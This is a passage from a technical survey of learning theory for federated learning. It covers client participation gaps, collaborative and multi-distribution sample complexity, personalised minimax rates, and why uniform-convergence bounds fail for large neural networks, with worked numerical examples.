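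The experiments used 1,000 simulated clients with data from CIFAR-10, SVHN, EMNIST and ImageNet. Bounds computed from 500 of the clients held for the whole population. Bounds for shifted populations also held, and they followed the true distribution of risk closely when the populations had different mixes of image resolutions and colours. But the experimenters could estimate ε because they had access to both populations. A server that sees only participants cannot, so it has to guess ε, and the reliability of the guarantee depends on that guess.

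In *Advocating for the Silent*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that clients are drawn at random from $\mathcal Q$. They multiply the loss on each outcome by the logarithm of one over its probability, reasoning that outcomes that are rare among participants may be common elsewhere. Their bound uses the joint version of this weight over all clients, which they assume to be independent, and this makes the bound hard to interpret. If 100 clients each have two equally likely outcomes, every joint outcome gets the weight 100 ln 2, or about 69, so a model with an average loss of 0.03 has a weighted risk of 2.1, which is not its risk on any population of new clients. The weighting and client-selection methods they derive from the bound did beat their baselines on three datasets.

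### Clients that can never take part

Some clients have no chance of joining training, so no reweighting can represent them. *Understanding Server-Assisted Federated Learning in the Presence of Incomplete Client Participation* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which more than 30% of clients never took part, even though the server sampled clients uniformly.

They prove that learning can then fail with any amount of data. Let ω be the fraction of clients that take part. For every learning algorithm there is a population, a participation pattern and a true labelling rule in the model class for which

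$$\Pr\Big[\text{error}>\frac{1-\omega}8\Big]>\frac1{20}.$$

When ω = 0.7, the error exceeds 3.75% with probability greater than 5%. The number of examples per client does not appear in this bound. The proof uses a population and a participation pattern that make the training data look the same under every possible labelling rule.

A small example gives an even larger error. Suppose 70 of 100 clients hold only photos of cats, and the other 30 hold only photos of dogs and never take part in training. Two labelling rules that agree on cats but disagree on dogs then produce identical training data. Under at least one of these rules, any algorithm has a probability of at least one half of getting dogs wrong, which gives it an error of 30% across all clients.

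This does not contradict the two-level bound, which goes to zero as K grows. Yang and colleagues allow the worst possible participation pattern, and they state that their theorem does not apply when participation is uniformly random or when clients do not differ. The two-level bound requires a random draw of clients, but the participation gap can be defined without one, and *Differentiated Aggregation to Improve Generalization in Federated Learning* (2024) defines it for an arbitrary distribution over participating clients.

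Yang and colleagues' remedy is to give the server its own small dataset, drawn from the whole population, and to train on it together with the clients' data. They prove that the excess risk on the population goes to zero as the combined dataset grows. Besides a Bernstein condition, the proof assumes that the excess risk on the population differs from the excess risk on the combined data by at most α times the β-th power of the latter. Much of the result follows from this assumption, because with a fixed α and β it already implies that a model close to the best on the combined data is also close to the best on the population.

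In the cats-and-dogs example, suppose the server holds 100 representative photos, 30 of them of dogs, alongside 42,000 cat photos from the participating clients. A model that gets every dog wrong has an excess risk of 30% on the population but only 0.07% on the combined data, so with β = 1 the constant α has to be about 420. Giving the server's photos half the total weight reduces α to 1 but raises the skewness to about 105, which leaves an effective sample size of roughly 400 out of 42,100.

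## How many examples a group of differing clients needs

An upper bound on error can be large because the problem is hard or because the proof overestimates the error. A lower bound helps distinguish these cases because it gives a number of examples that every algorithm needs on its hardest problem. Where the lower bound matches the upper bound, only further assumptions can improve the guarantee.

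### One predictor that fits every client

In *Collaborative PAC Learning*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) ask how many fewer examples K clients need if they learn together. They assume that one function in a class of VC dimension d labels every client's examples correctly. The learner must reach error at most ε on every client, with probability at least 1 − δ. Ignoring the dependence on δ, a single client needs about d/ε examples, so K clients that learn separately need about Kd/ε.

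Pooling equal amounts of data from each client does not reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case. A predictor with an average error of 1% across 100 clients may be wrong on every example from one of them. To guarantee an error of at most ε on each of K clients, the learner needs an average error of at most ε/K, which again requires about Kd/ε examples.

Blum and colleagues cut the factor K to the order of ln K if each client may have its own predictor, and to ln² K if all share one, provided that K is at most of order d. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, then reached ln K with a shared predictor. Their basic algorithm works as follows:

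1. Give every client a weight of 1.
2. Draw examples from the clients in proportion to their weights, and learn a classifier with an error of at most ε/120 on this mixture.
3. Test the classifier on fresh examples from each client, and double the weight of every client where the measured error exceeds ε/6.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 10 ln K rounds, which is 46 rounds for 100 clients.
5. Return a predictor that gives each input the label chosen by most of the 46 classifiers.

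This works if every learning step and test succeeds. In each round, the clients with an error above ε/12 hold at most a tenth of the total weight, since otherwise the error on the mixture would exceed ε/120. Only their weights can double, so the total grows by at most 10% per round and ends at most at about 8,000. A client with an error above ε/4 in more than 30% of the rounds would alone have a weight above 14,000, which is more than the total. Every client therefore has an error of at most ε/4 in at least 70% of the rounds, which is enough for the vote to have an error of at most ε.

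Each round costs about d/ε examples for learning and K/ε for testing. A refined version tolerates some failed rounds and needs a total of order

$$\frac{(d+K)(\ln K+\ln(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon}.$$

For d = 1,000, K = 100 and ε = 0.1, separate learning needs about 1,000,000 examples, while collaboration needs about 11,000, or 51,000 with the factor ln K. No algorithm can do much better, because for constant δ the lower bound is of order $\max(d\ln K,\,K\ln d)/\varepsilon$, which is 46,000 here.

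All of these figures leave out large constants. Learning to accuracy ε/120 in 46 rounds takes about 5,500 times as many examples as learning one client's task to accuracy ε, while separate learning takes only 100 times as many. With the printed constants, the basic algorithm is guaranteed to need fewer examples than separate learning only above roughly 11,000 clients. Chen, Zhang and Zhou did not try to optimise these constants in the theory, but with tuned constants their algorithms needed fewer examples than uniform sampling on several real datasets.

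### Why the learner has to choose where to sample

The saving comes from drawing more examples from the clients where the classifier does badly. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, asked how many rounds of such choices are necessary, still assuming that a perfect predictor exists. A learner that fixes all sample sizes in advance needs on the order of dK/ε examples. Even if only one client is hard, the learner doesn't know which one, so it must draw enough examples from every client to handle the hard case.

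With r rounds, their algorithm reduces the part of the sample size that depends on d to about $dK^{2/r}/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that if d is large enough and r is at most of order ln K, every r-round algorithm needs at least of order $dK^{1/r}/(r\ln^2K)$ examples on some problem.

The lower bound uses clients whose difficulty the learner cannot observe. Each input is a string of d bits, labelled by whether an unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Each client draws its inputs uniformly from an m-dimensional subspace. About m examples determine all of that client's labels, but with noticeably fewer, the learner can only guess at random on almost every new input. The subspaces are independent, so one client's examples don't help the learner label another's.

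Suppose one of the 100 clients has m = 1,000, ten have m = 100 and the other 89 have m = 10. These add up to 2,890 dimensions, so d = 3,000 is enough. A learner with three rounds can take about ten examples from every client, then about 100 from each of the 11 it has not yet solved, and finally about 1,000 from the last one, for a total of roughly 3,100. With two rounds it needs about 11,000 examples, because it must skip one of these steps, and with a single round it needs 100,000.

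A federation with 600 examples on every client holds 60,000 in total, almost twenty times what the three-round learner uses, yet it still gets half of the new labels wrong on the hardest client. The worst-client Rademacher bound was no better than the bound for training alone. When each client's dataset is fixed, this weakness therefore comes from the problem itself, and a better proof would not remove it.

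FedAvg's server can choose which clients join a round and how much weight they get, but a client that joins again still has the same 600 examples. On-demand sampling is possible if clients keep producing data, as phones do, or if a hospital can label more of its records. Without new data, the federation depends on the clients with the hardest tasks already having the most examples.

### When no predictor is perfect

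If no function fits all clients, the learner can only aim to come close to the best achievable worst-client risk:

$$\max_k L_k(\hat w)\;\le\;\min_{w\in W}\max_k L_k(w)+\varepsilon .$$

This problem, called multi-distribution learning, has the same objective as agnostic federated learning with all weightings allowed, but the learner may draw independent examples from any client at any time. If it draws the same number from each client, it needs about $dK/\varepsilon^2$ examples in total, or 10 million for d = 1,000, K = 100 and ε = 0.1.

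Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao showed in 2022 that, for a finite class, the number of examples needed is of order $(\ln|W|+K\ln(K/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. For classes of VC dimension d, their upper bound was $(d+K)/\varepsilon^2+dK/\varepsilon$ up to logarithmic factors, and their lower bound lacked the $dK/\varepsilon$ term. In the example, the upper bound is 1.1 million examples and the lower bound is 110,000. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, posed the gap as an open problem.

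Two papers closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds within months. Peng's *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) matched the lower bound up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of K/ε. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, by Zhang and colleagues, matched it up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm needs only an ordinary training routine, whereas Peng's takes exponential time even with one. The extra term in the earlier upper bound on the number of examples was an artifact of the methods used.

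Most of these algorithms treat learning as a game that alternates between improving the model and reweighting the clients, much as Mohri and colleagues' algorithm does. After many turns, the learner returns a predictor that picks one of the models at random. Zhang and colleagues need fewer examples because they reuse those from earlier turns, and they limit the total by tracking the largest weight that each client ever receives.

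The randomisation matters because, under mild conditions, any algorithm that must return a single deterministic model from the class needs on the order of $dK/\varepsilon^2$ examples on some problem, even if it can choose where to sample, as Zhang and colleagues prove. FedAvg returns such a model, so in the worst case on-demand sampling alone would not reduce the number of examples it needs from 10 million to 110,000.

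The number of rounds is also an obstacle. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues takes on the order of $\ln K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, about 460 in the example. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this to about $\sqrt K$, or ten, ignoring logarithmic factors, with nearly the same number of examples. They also show that the number of rounds must grow as some power of K for any approach of the same general kind. It is not known whether a different approach could use fewer.

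With 60,000 examples in total, the optimal rate gives an excess of $\sqrt{1{,}100/60{,}000}$, about 0.14, ignoring constants and logarithms. If each client has a fixed 600 examples, the worst-client guarantee for d = 1,000 is still vacuous.

### FedAvg or local training

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning*, study clients that may each have their own model. They compare FedAvg with purely local training and ask whether any algorithm can do much better than both. They measure client k's excess risk against its own best model $w_k^*$. They describe how much clients differ with a single number R, such that every $w_k^*$ lies within distance R of the average of these best models.

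The theorems assume the following:

- The parameters lie in a bounded convex set, and the loss is bounded and smooth.
- Every client's training loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction.
- The gradient of the loss at each client's best model has bounded variance.
- For the lower bound, clients hold similar numbers of examples, and K grows at most like a power of n.

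Both algorithms are assumed to reach the exact minimum of their training objective. If all the constants stay fixed, the expected excess risk is of order $1/N+R^2$ for FedAvg and $1/n$ for local training. No algorithm can guarantee less than the order of $\min(1/n,R^2)+1/N$. In the running example, without constants:

| Distance R | FedAvg | Local training | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000017 | 0.0017 | 0.000017 |
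| 0.01 | 0.00012 | 0.0017 | 0.00012 |
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

The method with the best possible rate switches from one of the two simple methods to the other at $R^2=1/n$, which is R = 0.041 here.

Estimating a mean shows why a compromise gains so little. Suppose that a client's examples have variance 1 and that the average over all clients is R away from the client's true mean. If the client puts weight λ on its own average and 1 − λ on the common one, and we ignore the small noise in the common average, the expected squared error is

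$$\frac{\lambda^2}{n}+(1-\lambda)^2R^2 .$$

The best λ reduces this to $R^2/(1+nR^2)$, which is never less than half of the smaller of $1/n$ and $R^2$. Blending can therefore at most halve the error, which leaves the rate unchanged. The earlier bound for interpolated data did not show even this gain, because its mismatch term was linear in λ.

A factor of two can matter in practice, and the theorem's constants can be much larger. The lower bound comes from logistic regression, where the formula for μ shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of features. With 784 features between −1 and 1 and a parameter set of diameter 1, μ is about $7\times10^{-13}$. The upper bound for local training contains 1/μ and the lower bound contains μ, so the two bounds are many orders of magnitude apart. Chen, Zheng and colleagues warn against concluding that the two baselines are sufficient in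 practice.

FedProx penalises the squared distance between each client's model and a shared one. Its bound on average excess risk is of order $\min(1/n,R/\sqrt n)+1/N$, which at R = 0.01 is 3.6 times the figure for FedAvg, but the bound is loose because of the analysis. FedProx becomes local training with no penalty and FedAvg with an infinite one, so its exact minimiser has the optimal rate for a suitable penalty. The looser bound applies to the approximate solution that the algorithm finds, and large penalties slow the optimisation. Chen, Zheng and colleagues conjectured in an earlier version of *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) that FedProx is optimal.

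Sometimes neither baseline is near-optimal. Suppose the 100 clients form ten groups of ten, with very similar clients within each group and large distances between groups. R is then large and, by the theorem, local training is the better baseline, with an excess risk of order 1/600. If the server can identify the groups, running FedAvg within each one reduces the excess risk to about 1/6,000. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to the hardest arrangement of clients for a given R, because clustered clients are an easier arrangement.

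Clients can choose between the baselines without knowing R, again by comparing the finished models on held-out data. Fine-tuning after FedAvg also has the optimal rate if each client stops at the right point, because fine-tuning gradually moves the FedAvg model to the local one. In a simulation with five clients and 100 examples each, fine-tuning stayed roughly as accurate as the better of the two baselines as R grew. Local training also needs no communication, and *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (2025) studies how to weigh that advantage against accuracy.

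### Measuring the gain for one client

A minimax rate describes the hardest case and doesn't show whether the federated model helps with a particular client's data. *Federated Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Clients* (Jiang and Vidyashankar, 2026) develops a test for this. It uses the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which averages the labels of training examples near the input and gives closer examples more weight. For each query point x, every client sends the server a weighted sum of labels and the sum of the weights. The server adds up each quantity across clients and divides the label total by the weight total to get the federated prediction F(x).

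The client combines it with its local prediction L(x), giving weight θ to F and 1 − θ to L. The reduction in expected squared error compared with L alone is exactly

$$2\theta A-\theta^2D,\qquad A=\mathbb E\big[(Y-L(X))(F(X)-L(X))\big],\quad D=\mathbb E\big[(F(X)-L(X))^2\big].$$

Suppose A = 0.01 and D = 0.04. Replacing the local model entirely (θ = 1) raises the squared error by 0.02, while replacing it partially (θ = 0.25) lowers the error by 0.0025. A client can therefore benefit from a federated model that is worse than its own.

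To estimate the gain, the client needs an audit sample independent of all the data used for fitting. Comparing the two predictors on the same audit examples is much more precise than estimating their risks separately. This paired comparison also works for error rates. If the federated classifier corrects the local one's errors on 6% of images and introduces new errors on 1%, the gain is 5 points. With 200 audit images, the standard error of that gain is about 1.8 points, so one client can often detect an improvement that separate Hoeffding bounds could not confirm.

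Their theory for F is asymptotic and covers one-dimensional inputs. For the estimate at a point to converge, it assumes:

- independent samples within and between clients, and fixed client weights;
- kernels (the functions that weight nearby examples) that integrate to 1, have mean zero and satisfy uniform moment bounds;
- bounded input densities, with bounded second derivatives both for the densities and for their products with the regression functions;
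- locally smooth second moments of the labels, and a combined density and noise level at the query point that do not vanish;
- a smoothing width $h_k$ that shrinks to zero on every client while $n_kh_k$ grows without limit.

A normal approximation also needs slightly more than two finite moments and a smoothing bias that is negligible compared with the noise. The clients' regression functions may differ, and the number of clients may grow. The result provides a test for a gain but no lower bound on what other methods could achieve.

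### When the data do not show whom to trust

A client could also learn from only some of the others. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) studies this choice in a setting that looks favourable. The task is binary classification with a fixed, finite VC dimension, and the same classifier is best for every client. All clients satisfy a Bernstein condition with exponent β, where β = 1 corresponds to low label noise and β = 0 places no restriction on the noise.

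Clients differ in how useful they are to a chosen target client. The transfer exponent $\rho_k$ measures this for client k: up to a constant, every classifier with excess risk e on client k has excess risk at most $e^{1/\rho_k}$ on the target. With $\rho_k=1$, client k's data are about as good as the target's own. With $\rho_k=2$, an excess risk of 0.01 on client k guarantees only 0.1 on the target.

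If the learner knows the exponents, all of them at least 1, the optimal rate for equal sample sizes is

$$\min_t\,(tn)^{-1/((2-\beta)\bar\rho_t)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\bar\rho_t$ is the average of the t smallest exponents and the target counts as a client with exponent 1. Suppose that β = 0 and that ten of the 100 clients, including the target, have exponent 1, while the other 90 have exponent 2. Ignoring constants, the formula gives 0.041 for the target alone, 0.013 for the ten good clients and 0.055 for all 100. Including everyone gives a worse guarantee than training alone, even though all clients have the same best classifier.

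With low noise (β = 1), pooling all the data is near-optimal for every target at once. With more noise, the learner can still reach the optimal rate if it is given the clients' ranking by transfer exponent. Mistakes in the ranking matter only if they move clients across the best cut-off.

Suppose the target has $n_0$ examples and each other client has $n$, with $\beta < 1$ and $n < 2/\beta - 1$. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, for a large enough number of clients, every learner without information about the clients has an excess risk of at least the order of $n_0^{-1/(2-\beta)}$ on some problem. This is the rate for the target's data alone, so the other clients' data do not guarantee a better rate. But a learner that has a ranking of the clients can make the excess risk as small as desired.

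The condition on n is severe. With n = 600, it requires β below 0.0033, and with β = ½ it allows at most two examples per client. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove a similar result without this condition, for any n and any β strictly between 0 and 1, but they require at least $n^{n\beta/(1-\beta)}$ clients. For n = 600 and β = ½ this is $600^{600}$, a number with 1,667 digits, so the theorem does not rule out success in any real federation with these values. They leave open whether learners can adapt when there are fewer clients.

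Their simpler example, with β = 0, shows how having more clients can make learning harder. All inputs are identical, one client's labels are right slightly more than half of the time, and every other client's labels are coin tosses. Suppose each client has 600 examples and the good client's labels are right 56.2% of the time. A learner that knows which client is good can take the majority vote of its labels and find the correct label at least 90% of the time. Among 100 million clients, about 120,000 of those with random labels would have an equally large majority for the wrong label by chance, and no learner could guarantee an error probability below about 15%. Among 100 clients, the expected number with such a majority is only 0.12.

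If the good client is much better than the others, the learner can find it, but pooling the clients' data may still fail. Suppose 90% of the good client's labels are right and the others' labels are coin tosses. The good client's 600 examples then favour the correct label by about 480 votes. With 10,000 clients, the others add a random margin with a standard deviation of about 2,450, so the pooled majority is wrong 42% of the time. Hanneke and Xu give an algorithm that avoids this. It rules out any classifier that does clearly worse on any one client's data, and returns one of those left. The coin-toss labels rarely rule out a classifier, so the good client's data determine the result.

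## Why bounds over a whole model class fail for large neural networks

Lower bounds explain why guarantees are weak on hard problems, but digit recognition is not a hard problem. McMahan and colleagues' convolutional network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST, yet at N = 60,000 the VC bound is vacuous for any class whose VC dimension exceeds roughly 11,000. The bound covers every model in the class, including models that no sensible training run would return. This problem is hard to fix for large networks.

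### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard image classifiers on the result. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied multi-distribution learning.) They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. They did not retune the training settings. These are the results without explicit regularisation:

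| Network and dataset | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 95.2% | 0.1% | 59.8% |

With true labels, all four networks reached a training accuracy of at least 99.5%. The small Inception network has a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 points with random ones, although the model class, the images and the training algorithm are the same. A bound on this gap that depends only on the class and the images has to hold in both cases, so it cannot be below 90 points.

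Another of their experiments comes very close to measuring Rademacher complexity. With probability p, they replaced each label with a uniformly random class, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every p they tried. With ten classes and p = 5/9, each label is wrong with probability exactly ½, so whether it is wrong is a fair coin toss. Measured against the true labels, a network that fits these labels has loss 1 on the examples with wrong labels and loss 0 on the rest. Its alignment with the tosses is therefore ½, the maximum, which makes the Rademacher bound vacuous.

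Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with only 2N + p weights can fit any labels on N distinct inputs with p coordinates, or 120,784 weights for 60,000 MNIST images. In their experiments, explicit regularisation often failed to stop networks from fitting random labels. With dropout and weight decay, Inception v3 still fitted 91% of random ImageNet labels, though AlexNet with weight decay did not converge on random CIFAR-10 labels.

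A natural reply is that training uses only a small, simple part of the class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) rejects this reply because a simple class could not have fitted the random labels. But the models that training reaches with true labels may form a much smaller set than those it reaches with random labels, and a bound could then be restricted to the smaller set.

### Norm-based bounds on trained models

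The usual way to describe such a smaller set is by the size of the weights. Zhang and colleagues give the figures needed to compute one such bound on MNIST, for a kernel model. A kernel model turns each image into a very long feature vector and fits a linear predictor to these vectors. Theirs fitted the training labels exactly and had a test error of 1.2%, with a weight norm of about 220. If the kernel is Gaussian, as in their CIFAR-10 test, every feature vector has length 1. Treating the model as a single predictor and the loss as having slope 1, the complexity term is

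$$\frac{2Br}{\sqrt N}=\frac{2\times220}{245}\approx1.8 ,$$

which is vacuous. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the test error halved to 0.6%, but the norm rose to 390 and the bound to 3.2.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a similar mismatch in real networks. They trained a network with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, with batches of one image, until it classified 99% of the training images by a margin of at least 10, where the margin is the correct digit's score minus the highest other score. As they increased the number of training images, $N$, the test error fell like $N^{-0.43}$, but two published norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as $N^{0.68}$. At these rates, going from one client's 600 images to all 60,000 would divide the test error by 7 and multiply the bounds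 by at least 23.

The bounds grow because training on more images moves the weights further from their starting point. One of them has the form

$$\frac{5\sqrt{1024}}{\sqrt N}\times\frac{r\,\prod_k\|W_k\|}{10}\times\text{distance},$$

without constants and logarithms. Here r is the largest length of an image, and $\|W_k\|$ is the most that layer k can stretch a vector. The distance is how far training moved the layers, relative to these stretching factors. At N = 60,000 the first factor is 0.65. A network without bias terms cannot reach a margin of 10 unless the second factor is at least 0.7. The bound is therefore vacuous if the distance exceeds about 2.2, however favourable the weights are otherwise. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

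### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

These bounds might be loose only because norms describe the reachable models badly. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore looked at the smallest class that could still give a guarantee, which contains only the models that the algorithm produces on typical datasets from the true distribution. They constructed a problem where even this class is too large:

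1. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has a signal part $x_1=2yu$, where u is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt N$, and a noise part $x_2$ with D coordinates. The noise is Gaussian, unrelated to the label, and has a squared length of about 32.
2. The model is linear and starts at zero. Training adds $y\,x$ to the weights for every example, which gives $w_1=2Nu$ and $w_2=\sum_i y_i x_{2,i}$.
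3. On a new example, y times the model's output must be positive for a correct answer. The signal contributes 4, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{N/D}$. For N = 60,000 and D = 576N, about 35 million, this is 1.33. The model is wrong only if the noise falls three standard deviations below its mean, so its test error is 0.13%.
4. On a training example, $w_2$ contains that example's own noise, which contributes another 32. The total is about 36, and the training error is zero.
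5. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example. The contribution of 32 becomes −32 and the total is about −28, so the model gets every one of these 60,000 examples wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered dataset S′ is as likely as S. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a set of datasets with total probability δ, but this set must be the same for every model. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, neither S nor S′ is in the set, so the bound must hold for the model trained on S when its empirical risk is measured on S′. That model has a risk of 0.0013 but an empirical risk of 1 on S′. Any two-sided bound is therefore at least 0.9987, even though almost every model in the class has a test error near 0.13%.

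For comparison, the weight norm in this example is $6\sqrt N$, and the usual norm-based bound comes to about 1.9 whatever N is.

The model's error on S′ is higher than its risk, which is the harmless direction. A one-sided bound, which only limits how far risk can exceed empirical risk, would not have to cover this case. Rademacher complexity stays the same when all the coin tosses are reversed, so it cannot separate the two directions, and $2\,\mathfrak R_N$ limits the gap in both. Nagarajan and Kolter think it is difficult to make any existing tool purely one-sided. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually written as one-sided, give nearly vacuous guarantees here.

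Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in a trained network. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The training sets had between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples, and test error fell like $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of examples $N$ grew. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new dataset has the same distribution as the old one, but the network misclassified every point in it. They conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has small distortions around the training points. These distortions rarely affect new data, but they cause uniform convergence to fail. The results concern training without explicit regularisation, and Nagarajan and Kolter do not rule out that uniform convergence works with weight decay.

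### Limits on any generalisation measure

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks and reported surprising failures as well as some promising measures. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) examined whether any measure could be accurate for all algorithms and distributions. It considers every rule that estimates the risk from the trained model and the training data. If the model class has VC dimension d and the number of training examples N is at most d/2, every such rule is off by about ⅛ or more in a large share of cases.

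Suppose the class can label d images in every possible way. Label these images at random, and draw a training set that contains at most half of them. One learner always returns the same labelling, which happens to be the true one. Another returns a random labelling that agrees with the training data. In both cases, the estimator is given a model that fits the training data and looks random elsewhere. The first model makes no errors, but the second is wrong on about half of the images outside the training set, which is at least a quarter of all the images, so no single estimate can be within ⅛ of both error rates.

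For 60,000 examples, the theorem requires a model class of VC dimension 120,000. A two-layer network on MNIST-sized inputs reaches that dimension with 240,784 weights under Zhang and colleagues' construction.

Knowing the training algorithm may not be enough to estimate a model's error accurately. Suppose an algorithm favours certain labelling rules and learns them well. With too little data, a rule outside this group can produce a training set that one of the favoured rules also fits, and the algorithm then returns the favoured rule, which is wrong. Gastpar and colleagues analyse this for linear rules modulo 11, where two different rules disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so the trained model's error is either 0 or about 91%. For algorithms with a linear preference of this kind, they show that no estimator comes within 0.45 of the true error with probability above 0.6 on every distribution.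 Choosing between the two possible errors by coin toss achieves a probability of 0.5.

The theorems do not show that a particular bound is loose on a particular dataset. The first theorem uses labels assigned by coin toss, unlike the labels of real photographs. Gastpar and colleagues accept that researchers can reasonably disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover. They recommend that researchers proposing new bounds state the distributions for which the bounds should be tight, or make suitable assumptions about the algorithm. The risk can still be estimated on held-out data, which is outside their framework.

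Later work has not solved this problem. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* still treats the success of such large model classes as a puzzle.

### The same failures with 100 clients

These examples use a single IID sample, but they also apply to federated learning. A theorem that holds for any number of clients must hold for K = 1, where the data are a single IID sample. If it allows arbitrary client distributions, it must also hold for 100 clients that share one distribution. In either case, a bound over the whole class can be no better than one for IID data.

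A uniform bound can still fail when the clients' data are required to differ. In Nagarajan and Kolter's construction, suppose 50 clients hold only examples labelled +1 and the other 50 hold only examples labelled −1. Reversing the noise changes neither the labels nor which client holds an example, so S′ still has the same distribution as S on every client. FedAvg also learns the same classifier as training on the pooled data. The change that each example makes to the weights does not depend on the current weights, so when every client makes one pass over its 600 examples, the average of the 100 models is the pooled model divided by 100, which gives the same answers. Its error on new data is 0.13% on every client, but a uniform bound on the out-of-sample gap is still at least 0.9987.

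When a client trains its own model on 600 examples, Gastpar and colleagues' first limit applies if the model class has a VC dimension of at least 1,200. A two-layer network on MNIST images reaches that dimension with 3,184 weights.

### Applying uniform convergence to a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, answer that the bound need not cover the trained model itself. They compare the trained model ŵ with a surrogate Q, a related model that may depend on the training data:

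$$\mathbb E[L(\hat w)-\hat L(\hat w)]=\mathbb E[L(\hat w)-L(Q)]+\mathbb E[L(Q)-\hat L(Q)]+\mathbb E[\hat L(Q)-\hat L(\hat w)] .$$

Only the middle term needs uniform convergence, and only over the class of possible surrogates. The other two terms are the differences in risk and in training loss between the trained model and the surrogate.

The main example in Negrea and colleagues' paper is linear regression with more features than examples and label noise of variance σ². The learner returns the smallest weight vector that fits every noisy label exactly. Its training loss is 0, but if the inputs vary in enough weak directions, its risk approaches σ², the lowest possible. Negrea and colleagues prove that this result cannot be derived from uniform convergence. For any class that contains the fitted model with probability above ⅔, the expected value of the largest gap between risk and training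 loss does not settle at or below 1.5σ².

The surrogate is the smallest weight vector that fits the same inputs with noise-free labels. Its training loss on the noisy labels and its risk are both about σ². Uniform convergence does hold for the class of these surrogates, and the gap of σ² appears in the last term of the decomposition.

How much uniform convergence contributes depends on the example. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear problem, one possible surrogate is the trained model with $w_2$ set to zero. It makes no errors on any data, so the last two terms vanish and the first is 0.13%. That figure comes from the calculation with three standard deviations, which doesn't use uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter had already objected that a bound for this simplified classifier would not fully explain why the original one generalises. Negrea and colleagues describe the method as separating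 the part that uniform convergence explains from the part it does not.

The method also doesn't give a numerical bound for a trained network. The surrogate in the regression example depends on the noise-free labels, which nobody has, so it can be used in the proof but not computed.

### Small classes on frozen features

Uniform convergence remains informative if the class is small. In some federations, the clients train only a simple predictor on the features from a fixed, pretrained encoder. Suppose the encoder is a ResNet-50, which turns an image into 2,048 features, and the predictor is a linear binary classifier. The VC dimension is then 2,049, and the complexity term for 60,000 examples is 0.55. If the norm product is at most 10, the norm-based term is 0.08, as before.

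A linear model does not guarantee a useful bound, as the kernel model and Nagarajan and Kolter's example both show. At N = 60,000, the norm-based term is below 1 only if the norm product is below about 122. The encoder must also be trained on other data, because otherwise the model class depends on the training sample. The improvement applies only to new data from participating clients, since the term for new clients is still 2 at a norm product of 10.

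*Operator-Theoretic Framework for Gradient-Free Federated Learning* (Kumar, Brucker and colleagues, 2025) claims a much stronger bound for predictors on frozen features. For each class, every client builds a function that maps any input to a nearby weighted combination of the client's own examples from that class. The distance the function moves a new input is the client's score for that class, and a higher score means the input is less like those examples. The clients send their scores to the server, which predicts the class with the lowest score on any client. This method needs no gradients or repeated rounds.

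On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages on 20 topics, the method reached 84.7% accuracy with the most uneven split of the data among 100 clients. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 61.0%. But the figures for the earlier methods come from previous papers in which parts of the models were trained, so some of the difference may be due to the encoder.

The theory considers predictors of the form

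$$h(x)=\Phi(x)\cdot\frac1{N_c}\sum_{i\in c}\Phi(x_i),$$

where Φ takes values between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over the $N_c$ training examples of class c. Kumar and colleagues state that the Rademacher complexity of this class is at most $1/\sqrt N$. For squared error, this bounds the gap for each class of labels by

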